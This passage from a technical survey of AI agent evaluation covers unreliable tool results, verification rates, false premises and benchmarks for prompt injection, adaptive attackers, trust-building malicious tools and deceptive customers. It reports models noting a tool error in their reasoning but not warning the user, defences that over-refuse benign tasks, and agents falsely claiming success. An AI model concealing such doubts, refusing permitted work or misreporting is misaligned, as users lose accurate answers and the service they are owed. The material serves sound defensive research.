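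On τ-bench, a trained clarifier raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 additional steps per task. With an untrained clarifier, Qwen3-8B, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success fell slightly to 23.0%. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions the trained model could ask, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or declined. The gains are modest, and most came from 50 airline tasks, where each task is worth two percentage points.

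Information can also be useless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights with the same airline and different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her, but only her arrival deadline can decide between the flights. CLEAT therefore trains on the difference that a question makes to the outcome:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

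Q(h, z) is the expected result if the agent asks about z after history h and then continues. V(h) is the expected result if the agent instead continues as it normally would, which may include asking later. The classical value of information assumes that the agent uses the answer optimally, while g depends on how this agent would use it.

In the refund example, asking the customer immediately has an expected value of 0.90. That is 1.50 more than the agent would get by refunding A at once (−0.60), but 0.03 less than it would get by looking up the delivery notes and asking only if needed (0.93). A question loses value as the agent gets better at managing without it, so CLEAT keeps re-estimating g during training. It runs several continuations with the question and several without, all from the same point in a conversation and with the same hidden goal, and takes the difference between their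 average results. A small controller learns to predict that difference and asks only when the prediction is positive.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In travel planning it reached 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative. IN3 tests whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, a distinction that HiL-Bench's training leaves untested. On IN3, CLEAT reached 84.0% against 77.5%. In two other settings its lead was under one point, less than the variation between training runs.

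Agents trained using information gain to choose which questions to explore scored 3.3 points lower on airline service tasks and 2.0 points lower on telecom service tasks than agents trained without such guidance. After normal training, the agent still reached 59.5% in travel planning when the controller was removed, so a large part of the improvement was in the agent itself.

CLEAT's method depends on replaying a conversation with the same user goal, once with a question and once without. This is easy with a simulated user, but a real customer can't have the same conversation twice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works with real users.

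## Building scenarios with misleading information and measuring verification

The refund example assumed that the delivery notes are never misleading. Suppose instead that in a fraction e of all cases, the notes name the wrong order when they would otherwise have named the right one. An agent that believes the notes then scores 0.93 − 4e on average, because each such case turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3. Asking the customer immediately scores 0.90 on average, so the lookup is the better first move only if e is below 0.75%. The agent may also find a wrong order number harder to notice than a missing one, since nothing in the notes looks incomplete.

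Nobody has to plant such errors. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant at a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". For the year 1920, the archive held 4,772. The search had worked, but its output left out the limit, so an agent could repeat the output faithfully and still misinform the user. Search engines also return outdated pages, and users state things that aren't so. (Instructions that an attacker hides in a result are a separate problem, because they redirect the agent to a different task.)

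### Corrupting a result

Suppose the customer has ordered two kettles and only order A has arrived, so she must be returning A. The evaluator can test how the agent handles a false delivery record as follows.

1. Run the tool normally and record the true result: A delivered, B in transit.
2. Change only the part that bears on the answer. Here, swap the two statuses and leave the rest of the record alone.
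3. Choose how plausible the false result should be. Swapped statuses look ordinary, while a delivery date in 1871 doesn't.
4. Decide whether the error occurs once or every time the agent repeats the lookup.
5. Leave the agent some route to the truth, such as the carrier's tracking page or the customer herself.
6. Run each task with the true result, with the false one and without the tool.

Editing a tool's output to mislead an agent can spoil the test if the edit changes the wrong value or leaves the correct answer visible. In ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a program between the agent and its tools runs each tool normally and then edits the output. It leaves the source tables unchanged, so the agent can still find the correct answer there. Tao and Yin audited 3,319 recorded edits and flagged 204 because an operation meant to reverse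 the sign of the answer had picked the first number in the output instead. In a separate test on a table of penguin measurements, all four altered results that reached the single-attempt agent still contained the correct answer next to the false one. Passing such a test doesn't show that an agent can resist misleading information, so evaluators should log every result before and after editing.

Evaluators should also record whether the false result reached the agent, since agents sometimes finish without calling the tool. In the main ToxicBench experiment, the agent received a false result in 74% to 86% of runs.

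Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, varied the plausibility of web search results in three steps. For a question asking who the German chancellor is, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The invented version named "Teslan Fengrave", who doesn't exist. The unrelated version gave "11", the answer to another question in the set, which an agent could reject without knowing anything about German politics.

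If an error occurs only once, repeating the lookup returns the correct result. But a buggy tool or an outdated source returns the same wrong result every time, so repeating the lookup seems to confirm it.

The agent needs a way to find the truth other than the false result. Jeffries wrote false answers, such as that an archive has exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three language models whether the tool's output supported them. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts when the output was misleading and rejected them in all 90 when it disclosed the missing facts. These figures cover three of the four kinds of defect he studied. For the fourth, a confusion between two numbering systems, the new wording made little difference. The misleading output did support the false answers, so the models weren't careless in accepting them. In a follow-up with 46 false answers that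 agents had actually given, Jeffries supplied the missing facts separately. The models still accepted 61% when asked whether the answer was supported, but none when asked whether it was correct. An instruction to verify should therefore tell the agent to check whether the answer is correct.

### When a tool is worse than none

Comparing true tool results with false ones shows how much an error lowers an agent's performance, but not whether the agent would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the agent's prompt and available moves the same and varying only whether the tool returns true evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The tasks come from three datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and answers are scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. In FEVER,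 the agent judges whether the evidence supports a claim. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, for which the agent has a calculator.

| Model and task | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

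In every row, the misled agent did worse than the agent that received nothing. The three scores also show how unreliable a tool can be before it does more harm than good. If it misleads the agent on a share e of questions and works properly on the rest, the break-even point is

e = (true − none) / (true − misleading)

On HotpotQA, this is 56% (22.5 / 40.1) for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% (13.1 / 63.0) for GPT-4o. GPT-4o can answer more questions without a tool, so a good tool helps it less and a bad one hurts it more.

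In the misleading HotpotQA setting, every search returned passages from the wrong pages. When the wrong passages were closer to the topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still less than half its score without evidence. When the early evidence was misleading but later searches worked, it recovered to 39.1.

These scores don't show how the agents failed. Random guessing among FEVER's three labels would be right a third of the time, and 11% is far below that. The agents probably often replied that the evidence was insufficient, or never reached an answer. An evaluator can only distinguish these failures from believing a falsehood by planting a specific false answer and checking whether the agents give it.

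### What to count

After planting a specific falsehood in a scenario, evaluators can compute six measures from the log and the final answer. The first five use only runs in which the falsehood reached the agent.

- Adoption rate: the share of runs whose final answer contains the falsehood.
- Override rate: the adoption rate on items that the agent gets right without the tool.
- Checking rate: the share of runs in which the agent gathers new, relevant evidence after receiving the falsehood. A remark that the result "may need verification" doesn't count.
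- Adoption after checking: the share of runs in which the agent gathers such evidence and still gives the false answer.
- Disclosure: the share of runs in which the final answer tells the user about the conflict.
- False distrust: the share of runs with a true result in which the agent rejects it as wrong.

Suppose two agents each adopt the false delivery record in 40 of 100 runs. The first agent checks in 50 runs and gets all of those right, but adopts the falsehood in 40 of the 50 runs where it doesn't check. The second checks in all 100 runs and still adopts the falsehood in 40. Telling the agents to check more often should help the first but not the second, which already checks every time.

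A high adoption rate alone doesn't show that an agent relies on tools too much. In Yang and colleagues' search tests, the 14 models averaged 55% accuracy without the tool, while the six models tested with true results averaged 94%. An agent that disbelieved every search result would have an adoption rate of zero but would get many more questions wrong. Even a careful agent has little reason to doubt a plausible falsehood if it knows nothing about the subject and every search returns the same claim.

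The override rate excludes items that the agent could not answer correctly on its own. Yang and colleagues include an item if the agent answers it correctly in at least two of three runs without the tool. But an agent that is right two times in three should usually defer to a tool that is right 95 times in 100. Abandoning a correct answer for the tool's result is clearly a mistake only when the agent had good reason to doubt that result, for instance because it was absurd or the agent could have done the calculation reliably itself.

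### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues had agents answer 418 factual questions using web search, summarize papers and novels using a sub-agent, and solve 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The sub-agent, a second language model, read each document and reported back, so the main agent never saw the documents. For arithmetic, the researchers multiplied or divided each number in the code's output by a fixed factor and also reversed its sign in half of the problems. The table gives averages over the 14 models, most of them the smaller or cheaper members of their families.

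| Tool | Change to the result | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | Answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
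| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Some of these errors are hard to excuse because the models could answer correctly on their own. On questions whose answers never change, they gave up a correct answer in 54% of runs with a plausible falsehood. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, for example, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. In arithmetic, the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, but adopted the slightly wrong number on 49% to 60% of those they could solve. Most models detected a reversed sign. With the smaller factors, they adopted 15% of results with the wrong sign and 56% of those with the right sign, so they seem to catch errors that are visible at a glance but miss those that require recalculation.

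A model's behavior with one tool is a poor guide to its behavior with another. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of the slightly wrong arithmetic results and 68% of the plausible search results. In a search test with 90 questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted 49% to 59% of plausible falsehoods, with override rates of 33% to 40%. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate is 14% to 55%.

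The arithmetic results may partly reflect obedience, because the prompt instructed the agents to use the code executor. When the same wrong numbers appeared in the user's message, without a tool, the average adoption rate among six models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. In search, the same change made little difference (75.4% against 77.4%).

In a test of multiple-choice questions about long documents, agents adopted a sub-agent's false claim 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. This is one of the most alarming results but also one of the least informative, because the agents could access the text only through the sub-agent's report. Without the report, they averaged 40% on questions with four options, so many of their correct answers were probably guesses, and it is sensible to give up a guess in favour of a report. A test that combined two tools is better evidence of harm. Agents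 had to retrieve a fact and use it in a calculation, and their accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned plausible errors.

### Doubts that the user never hears about

Yang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in runs that ended with the false answer. In arithmetic, two Qwen reasoning models noted a problem with the tool's result in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in their reasoning in 73% and 64%. They warned the user in 0 of 355 and 12 of 173 runs, respectively. The figures for noting a problem include complaints about formatting and rounding, so they overstate how often the models suspected the number itself. Writing down the correct value is stronger evidence of that suspicion.

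Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained a falsehood came with a warning. The figure was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned users in about half of its search answers that contained a falsehood.

The way the researchers corrupted the tool's output may explain why doubt so rarely changed the answer. Nearly every model ran code more often when the output was false, but the researchers used the same factor throughout a problem, so a model that repeated a calculation got the same wrong number, which looked like confirmation. The model could still have compared the tool's result with its own and reported both. Disclosure needs its own score because an agent that can't resolve a conflict can still report it to someone who might.

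### What the check returns

ToxicBench logs whether the agent checked and what each check returned. In one task, the agent must find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name, while the original table still has the correct pair. Checking whether the amount is plausible would not reveal the error, so the agent has to look at the rows again.

A GPT model tested in three agent frameworks had success rates of 92% to 99% with true results and 59% to 67% with false ones. The agent adopted the false answer without checking it in 27% to 53% of the runs in which it received a false result. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents checked in an average of 67% of runs after receiving outdated documentation about the data, and they nearly always recovered when they checked. They checked in an average of only 21% of runs after receiving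 a wrongly scaled total.

Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at each task. The error occurred only once, so later lookups could return the correct information.

| Design | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Second attempt from scratch | 100% |
| Second attempt, told to check the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors in both attempts | 97% |

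Starting again worked best, even though nobody told the agent to verify anything. The scoring program probably underrates the design that scored 90%, because on 20 tasks that people also graded, the program passed that design 80% of the time and the people passed it every time. The ranking of the three designs is therefore uncertain, but the experiment shows that an evaluator who adds a verification step should compare it with a plain retry.

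When errors could recur, extra checks gave much less protection. Tao and Yin corrupted each eligible result with a probability between 25% and 100%, over 1,572 runs with the two-attempt designs. At 100%, agents checked in at least 90% of the affected runs for every design and type of task, and never adopted the false answer without a check. But they adopted it after checking in 3% to 38% of those runs, a failure that the checking rate alone would not reveal.

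Across all four probabilities, 101 runs ended with the false answer after a check. In 78 of them, every check had also returned false evidence. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered output, but an automatic search found the correct answer in that output in only one run. These results therefore provide little evidence that the agents ignored the correct answer when they had it.

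A smaller experiment with 24 tasks supports this explanation. Agents that had begun with false evidence received either true or false evidence at the second stage. When the new evidence was true, they recovered in all 48 runs where they started again and in 47 of the 48 where they reviewed their earlier work. They never recovered when the new evidence was also false.

Evaluators should therefore separate the cases where an agent checked misleading information and still adopted it, according to whether the check returned the truth. If it did, the agent weighed the evidence badly. Otherwise the agent needs an independent source, and a more careful agent with the same source would do no better.

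### The price of suspicion

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, found that agents used their checks well but didn't check often enough. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one tool result per run. Without a verification step, both models got every graded problem right when the tool results were true, but a false result lowered Haiku's accuracy to 72% and Sonnet's to 81%. They then tried three ways of adding verification. One required the agent to reconsider its answer before submitting it, and the other two offered an optional verification tool.

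| Policy, with a false result | Runs with a check | Correct after a check | Correct without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required second look | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional review by a fresh model | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional check by another method | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

Overall accuracy was 100% when the second look was required and about 80% under either optional policy. Nearly all of the optional policies' failures came from runs without a check. Those agents needed a stronger push to check, but that would not have helped the ToxicBench agents, whose checks kept returning false evidence. Neither accuracy nor the checking rate can distinguish the two cases on its own.

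This study's conditions favoured checking. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and repeating a call returned the true value, as happened in 11 of the 55 runs with a required second look. The agents also chose when to check, and may have done so when the error was easiest to spot.

The study also measures false distrust. When results were true and a second look was required, each model wrongly flagged a result in 1 of 31 runs (3.2%), and neither did when checks were optional. The false flags didn't make any final answer wrong. With so few runs, the true rates could be as high as 17% for the required look and 11% for optional checks, so the study can't show which policy causes more false distrust. Optional checks also give an agent fewer chances to distrust a result, so an evaluator should report false distrust alongside the checking rate on true results.

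Yang and colleagues also found a downside to suspicion when they tested three additions to the prompt. The first told agents to compare tool results with what they already knew, the second to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to disclose conflicts to the user. Each pair below gives the change in accuracy when tool results were true, then the change in how often agents adopted plausible falsehoods, both in percentage points averaged over six models.

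| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 / −5.3 | −4.5 / −9.8 | +0.2 / −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 / −4.0 | +1.8 / −4.0 | +0.1 / −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 / −2.9 | −1.8 / −1.0 | +0.1 / −1.6 |

Whether an instruction is worth adding depends on how often the tool is wrong. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the instruction to compare would do more good than harm in search only if more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3), or 38%, of results were false, and few people would keep using a search engine that unreliable. The threshold for the instruction to verify is about 2%, which makes it the safer choice, although its effect is small and varies between models. For GPT-5.4 nano, it reduced adoption of false arithmetic results by 29 points but may have slightly increased adoption of false search results.

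The test design probably limits what verification could achieve in search, because the researchers also altered the results of further searches. Other remedies did no better. Labelling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption by 4 points. Only one of four standard training methods reduced adoption in all three models tested, by at most 5 points.

### False premises in the request

Users can mislead an agent too. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which turns exam questions into conversations. Half of the benchmark tests how agents handle false premises. For this half, a language model keeps all the original facts, adds wrong claims in a confident tone, and lists the claims that the agent must correct. For example, one physics question about particles crossing a detector includes the false claim that the length of their path doesn't affect how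 many survive. The simulated user also judges the agent's corrections and final answer.

The table compares accuracy on the original questions and on 400 questions with false premises. The last two columns show how often the agent corrected every false claim before answering and how often it asked a needless question.

| Model | Original questions | With false premises | All claims corrected | Needless question |
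|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 84% | 75% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 73% | 60% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 44% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on missing information | 74% | 63% | 64% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on false premises | 81% | 55% | 89% | 46% |

The first column averages the model's scores on the four source benchmarks, which Zhao and colleagues measured separately with a single turn per question, so the comparison is approximate. The last row shows that training on false premises raised accuracy by only about 10 points, while the share of conversations in which the model corrected every false claim rose by 71 points. The resulting model corrected the most falsehoods and also had the largest gap between its accuracy with and without them. Pointing out that a premise is wrong and solving the problem without it are evidently separate skills.

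The accuracy gains from training need independent confirmation. On one medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 65% to 99%, surpassing Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94%. Because that gain is so large for such a small model, researchers should check that no test questions leaked into the training data.

AskBench's strict scoring rule can penalize the right behavior. It requires the agent to use its first turn for clarification and answer in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every false claim in 74% of conversations but scored only 1%, because it answered in the first turn in 387 of the 400 conversations. When the user's message contains enough to show the mistake, correcting it and answering immediately is usually the most helpful response. For example, if a customer wrongly believes that her kettle has a five-year guarantee, asking her a question first would only delay telling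 her the actual terms.

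## Adversarial content and hostile users

If the shop's delivery notes name the wrong order in 0.5% of cases, looking them up is still the better first move in the refund example, because the break-even rate was 0.75%. But that calculation assumes that errors fall at random. A dishonest customer who can tamper with the notes will make them wrong where a wrong refund pays her, and if one false entry doesn't work, she can try another. Because an adversary has a goal and can adapt to the agent, a low error rate in the past is a poor guide to future losses.

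### Three ways to attack an agent

- Hidden instructions: an email, web page or tool result contains text telling the agent to do something the user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
- Shaped feedback: a tool returns results designed to win the agent's trust or steer it towards a harmful action, without giving any instruction.
- A hostile user: the person the agent is serving lies about the facts or keeps pressing for an action that the rules forbid.

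An agent that resists one kind of attack may fail against another. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

### The rates to report

Two benchmarks established the usual design for testing agents against hidden instructions. *InjecAgent* (2024) gives a model a single malicious tool result in a simulated exchange. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent choose its own tools and work through a whole task in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Programs check whether the final state meets the user's goal and whether it meets the attacker's, because an injection that fools the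 agent might also fool a language-model judge.

AgentDojo reports the first three of these rates, and the fourth completes the picture:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack: the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted;
- attack success rate: the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal;
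- needless refusal: the share of harmless tasks the agent declines.

Here are four agents with invented figures.

| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stops when content looks suspicious | 82% | 15% | 2% | 8% |
| Continues with the user's task | 88% | 80% | 5% | 1% |
| Obeys whatever it reads | 90% | 35% | 60% | 0% |

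If agents are ranked only on attack success, the useless agent comes first and the second agent beats the third, even though anyone who can plant suspicious text can stop the second from working. Some real defences have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, including the data the agent needs. Under one attack on a small model, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts than the researchers' own defence, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of the users' tasks.

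An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weak models fail at the attacker's task even when they try to do it. Evaluators can test whether the agent can achieve each attacker's goal when given it as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the AgentDojo benchmark, which now has over 900 test cases, includes this check.

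The tests also need harmless instructions in the content the agent reads. For example, a carrier might leave a note asking the shop to use a new tracking number, and following that third-party instruction may be part of the agent's job. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) used to test its defence, includes helpful instructions like this, so an agent that ignores all of them scores lower on utility.

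### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A static test uses attacks written before the defence was built. In 2024, one fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o in up to 47.7% of AgentDojo's cases. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of less than 25% for the best agents, but its results for GPT-4o are higher.) Such attacks mostly fail against newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that static attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work.

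An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the defended agent responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test a defence that had a 2% attack success rate on static AgentDojo, and raised that rate to 96%. AutoDojo, which generates new injections, also restored attack success against most defences that had suppressed the static attack.

The size of the gap between static and adaptive attack success rates depends on which cases the evaluator chooses. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low static rates had adaptive rates of up to 50%, but the adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable. A 50% rate means 20 successful attacks, which would be about 2% of the full benchmark if attacks on all the other cases failed. The experiment shows that the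 defences can fail, but not how often they would fail across ordinary tasks.

A failed attack can also make an agent look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026) tried an automated attacker on its defended models, but the attacker never got a signal it could use to improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. Evaluators can guard against this problem by first running the attacker on an undefended agent. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defended agent is not evidence that the defence works.

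A large number of successful attacks does not make a test thorough. Help Net Security covers what appears to be the same research as the 40-case study. Two automated attackers produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on a small model, and the researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each copy. Any one attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in at most 19 of 40 cases, and the other copy in at most 11. Chance could explain a difference of that size in one test, but the pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attributed it partly to repetition, since an automated attacker that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. Evaluators should therefore report the number of distinct techniques as well as the number of attacks.

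The team's defence, PIPETTE, trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while attackers with about 250 tries succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 hard cases. Without an attack, the hardened model solved 65.0% of the tasks, up from 61.9%, so the defence at least didn't make the agent overly cautious. The gain is three tasks if these are AgentDojo's 97.

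### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds, which is pass@k applied to the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what the attacker's success rate would be if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success.

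| Attempts | Measured success | Calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Over repeated attempts, the measured rate rises more slowly than the single-attempt rate would predict, presumably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist nearly every attack. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate therefore overstates the risk from repeated attacks, but reporting only that rate understates it.

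Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much the unit of counting matters. In its coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with reasoning | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with reasoning and added safeguards | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
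| Opus 4.8 without reasoning | 17.44% | 38 of 40 |

Against Opus 5 with reasoning, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 of 8,000, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Anthropic considers the test generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know the scenario in advance and risk detection with every attempt. But the test also favours Opus 5, because the attacker was trained on earlier models, and one trained against Opus 5 might do better.

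The card also compares models from different developers, using 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 5.5%, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The attacks are fixed and were chosen because they worked on several models, so the figures don't measure what an attacker could do by adapting to a particular model.

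Attack results for one kind of work don't transfer to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Opus 4.8's worse coding result a few months later probably reflects a stronger attacker rather than a weaker model, so rates from different system cards can't be treated as a trend.

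The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even for scenarios of this kind, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%.

Most of these figures come from developers testing their own models. In late 2026, Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which came last. Gray Swan isn't completely independent of developers, because it supplied the attacker for Anthropic's coding test and develops benchmarks with Nvidia. However, it says that it pays for the public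 evaluations itself, and the Nvidia result doesn't suggest favouritism.

### A tool that earns trust first

Unlike hidden instructions, which leave suspicious text in the log, some malicious tools behave normally while the agent tries them out. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools of this kind, which do harm only if the agent's final call has a particular combination of settings. Its benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, has 1,970 episodes and matches harmful cases with safe ones that have the same task and interface but include the safeguard missing from the harmful case, such as a review step. After three trial calls, a guard (a program that approves or blocks an agent's actions) must execute or reject the final call.

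The score combines the percentage of malicious calls accepted (AMR) with the percentage of normal calls rejected (RNR):

score = max(0, 100 − 2 × AMR − 1.5 × RNR)

A guard that rejects everything gets 100 − 150 and one that accepts everything gets 100 − 200, so both score zero.

| Guard | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, trained for this task | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
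| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Keyword rule | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |
| GuardAgent, an existing safeguard | 100% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5.4 blocked 78% of the malicious calls, which would look respectable in a test that included no normal calls. But it also rejected 80% of the normal calls, so it could not tell the two apart. The single score does not show the difference between this guard and one that accepts everything, and it depends on weights that Yan and colleagues describe as an assumption about how serious each type of error is. They print both error rates beside every score, so readers can apply their own weights.

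The paper acknowledges that the episodes are constructed rather than taken from real deployments, and that a guard can only execute or reject. An agent cannot ask the user or run a fourth trial, even when that would be sensible. The number of trials probably matters, because in a side experiment GPT-5.4 flagged nothing after one or two trial calls and scored best after six. VISTA-Guard also learned from episodes built the same way as the test episodes. On episodes from two other benchmarks, its score fell to 56.9, mainly because it rejected 25.5% of normal calls.

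TRUST-BENCH measures how well a guard judges prepared episodes, so an agent's own behaviour needs a separate test. The same applies to *ATBench* (2026), which pairs safe and unsafe records of complete episodes.

### Customers who lie or press

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the company's rules forbid, but they don't scheme to get them. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) turned the benchmark into a security test called τ-break. They gave an agent every airline task without the company's rules, listed the actions it took that weren't in the correct solution, and checked by hand which ones broke a rule, which yielded 20 tasks. For retail, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers first, which yielded 30 more.

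An attack succeeds only if the agent performs the forbidden action, so an agent that merely gets the booking wrong has failed the task without the attack succeeding. The strongest simulated attacker was a group of language models that read the company's rules, planned a misleading story and adjusted it to the agent's replies. The table gives results for GPT-4o as the airline agent.

| Simulated customer | Attack success |
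|---|---|
| Uses a generic jailbreak prompt | 35.0% |
| Asks plainly, as in τ-bench | 42.5% |
| Applies emotional pressure | 50.0% |
| Plans a deception around the rules | 70.0% |

The generic jailbreak worked no better than a plain request, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have greatly underestimated the risk. Each rate comes from 80 runs on just 20 tasks, and the absolute rates are outdated because the models are from 2024. The gap between the plain request and the planned deception is still large enough to take seriously.

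Because τ-break leaves out legitimate requests, an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score. *PolicyGuide* (2026) avoids this by using some τ²-bench tasks that the agent must refuse and others that it must carry out. Anthropic does the same for coding requests, with 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious prompts than Opus 5 (92.4% against 89.0%) but succeeded on fewer of the permitted ones (91.6% against 99.8%).

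Users can also be difficult without being dishonest. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that simulated users tend to be unrealistically cooperative. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) introduced simulated users who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. With these users, agents did significantly worse on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, an older dialogue benchmark, and made up more information. Missing information can't explain the failures, because the users still supply everything the task requires.

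Impatient customers make good controls for hostile ones. In the refund shop, two impatient customers could both insist that a manager has approved their refund, when only one has an approval on file. An agent that gives both the same answer isn't checking the record. It either trusts the claim and pays both, or reacts to the tone and refuses both.

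## Measuring when the agent stops

An agent that refuses both impatient customers ends one of the two episodes too soon, because a look at the record would have turned up the approval. That is the first of four mistakes an agent can make in ending an episode:

- Stopping too early: the agent answers or gives up although a further step would have been worth its cost.
- Continuing past the point of use: the agent keeps searching, asking or acting when no further step can pay for itself.
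- Missing an impossible task: the agent keeps trying, or hands in some result, when it should have declined. The opposite error is declining a task it could have done.
- Claiming success falsely: the agent's last message reports work that the log or the database shows it didn't do.

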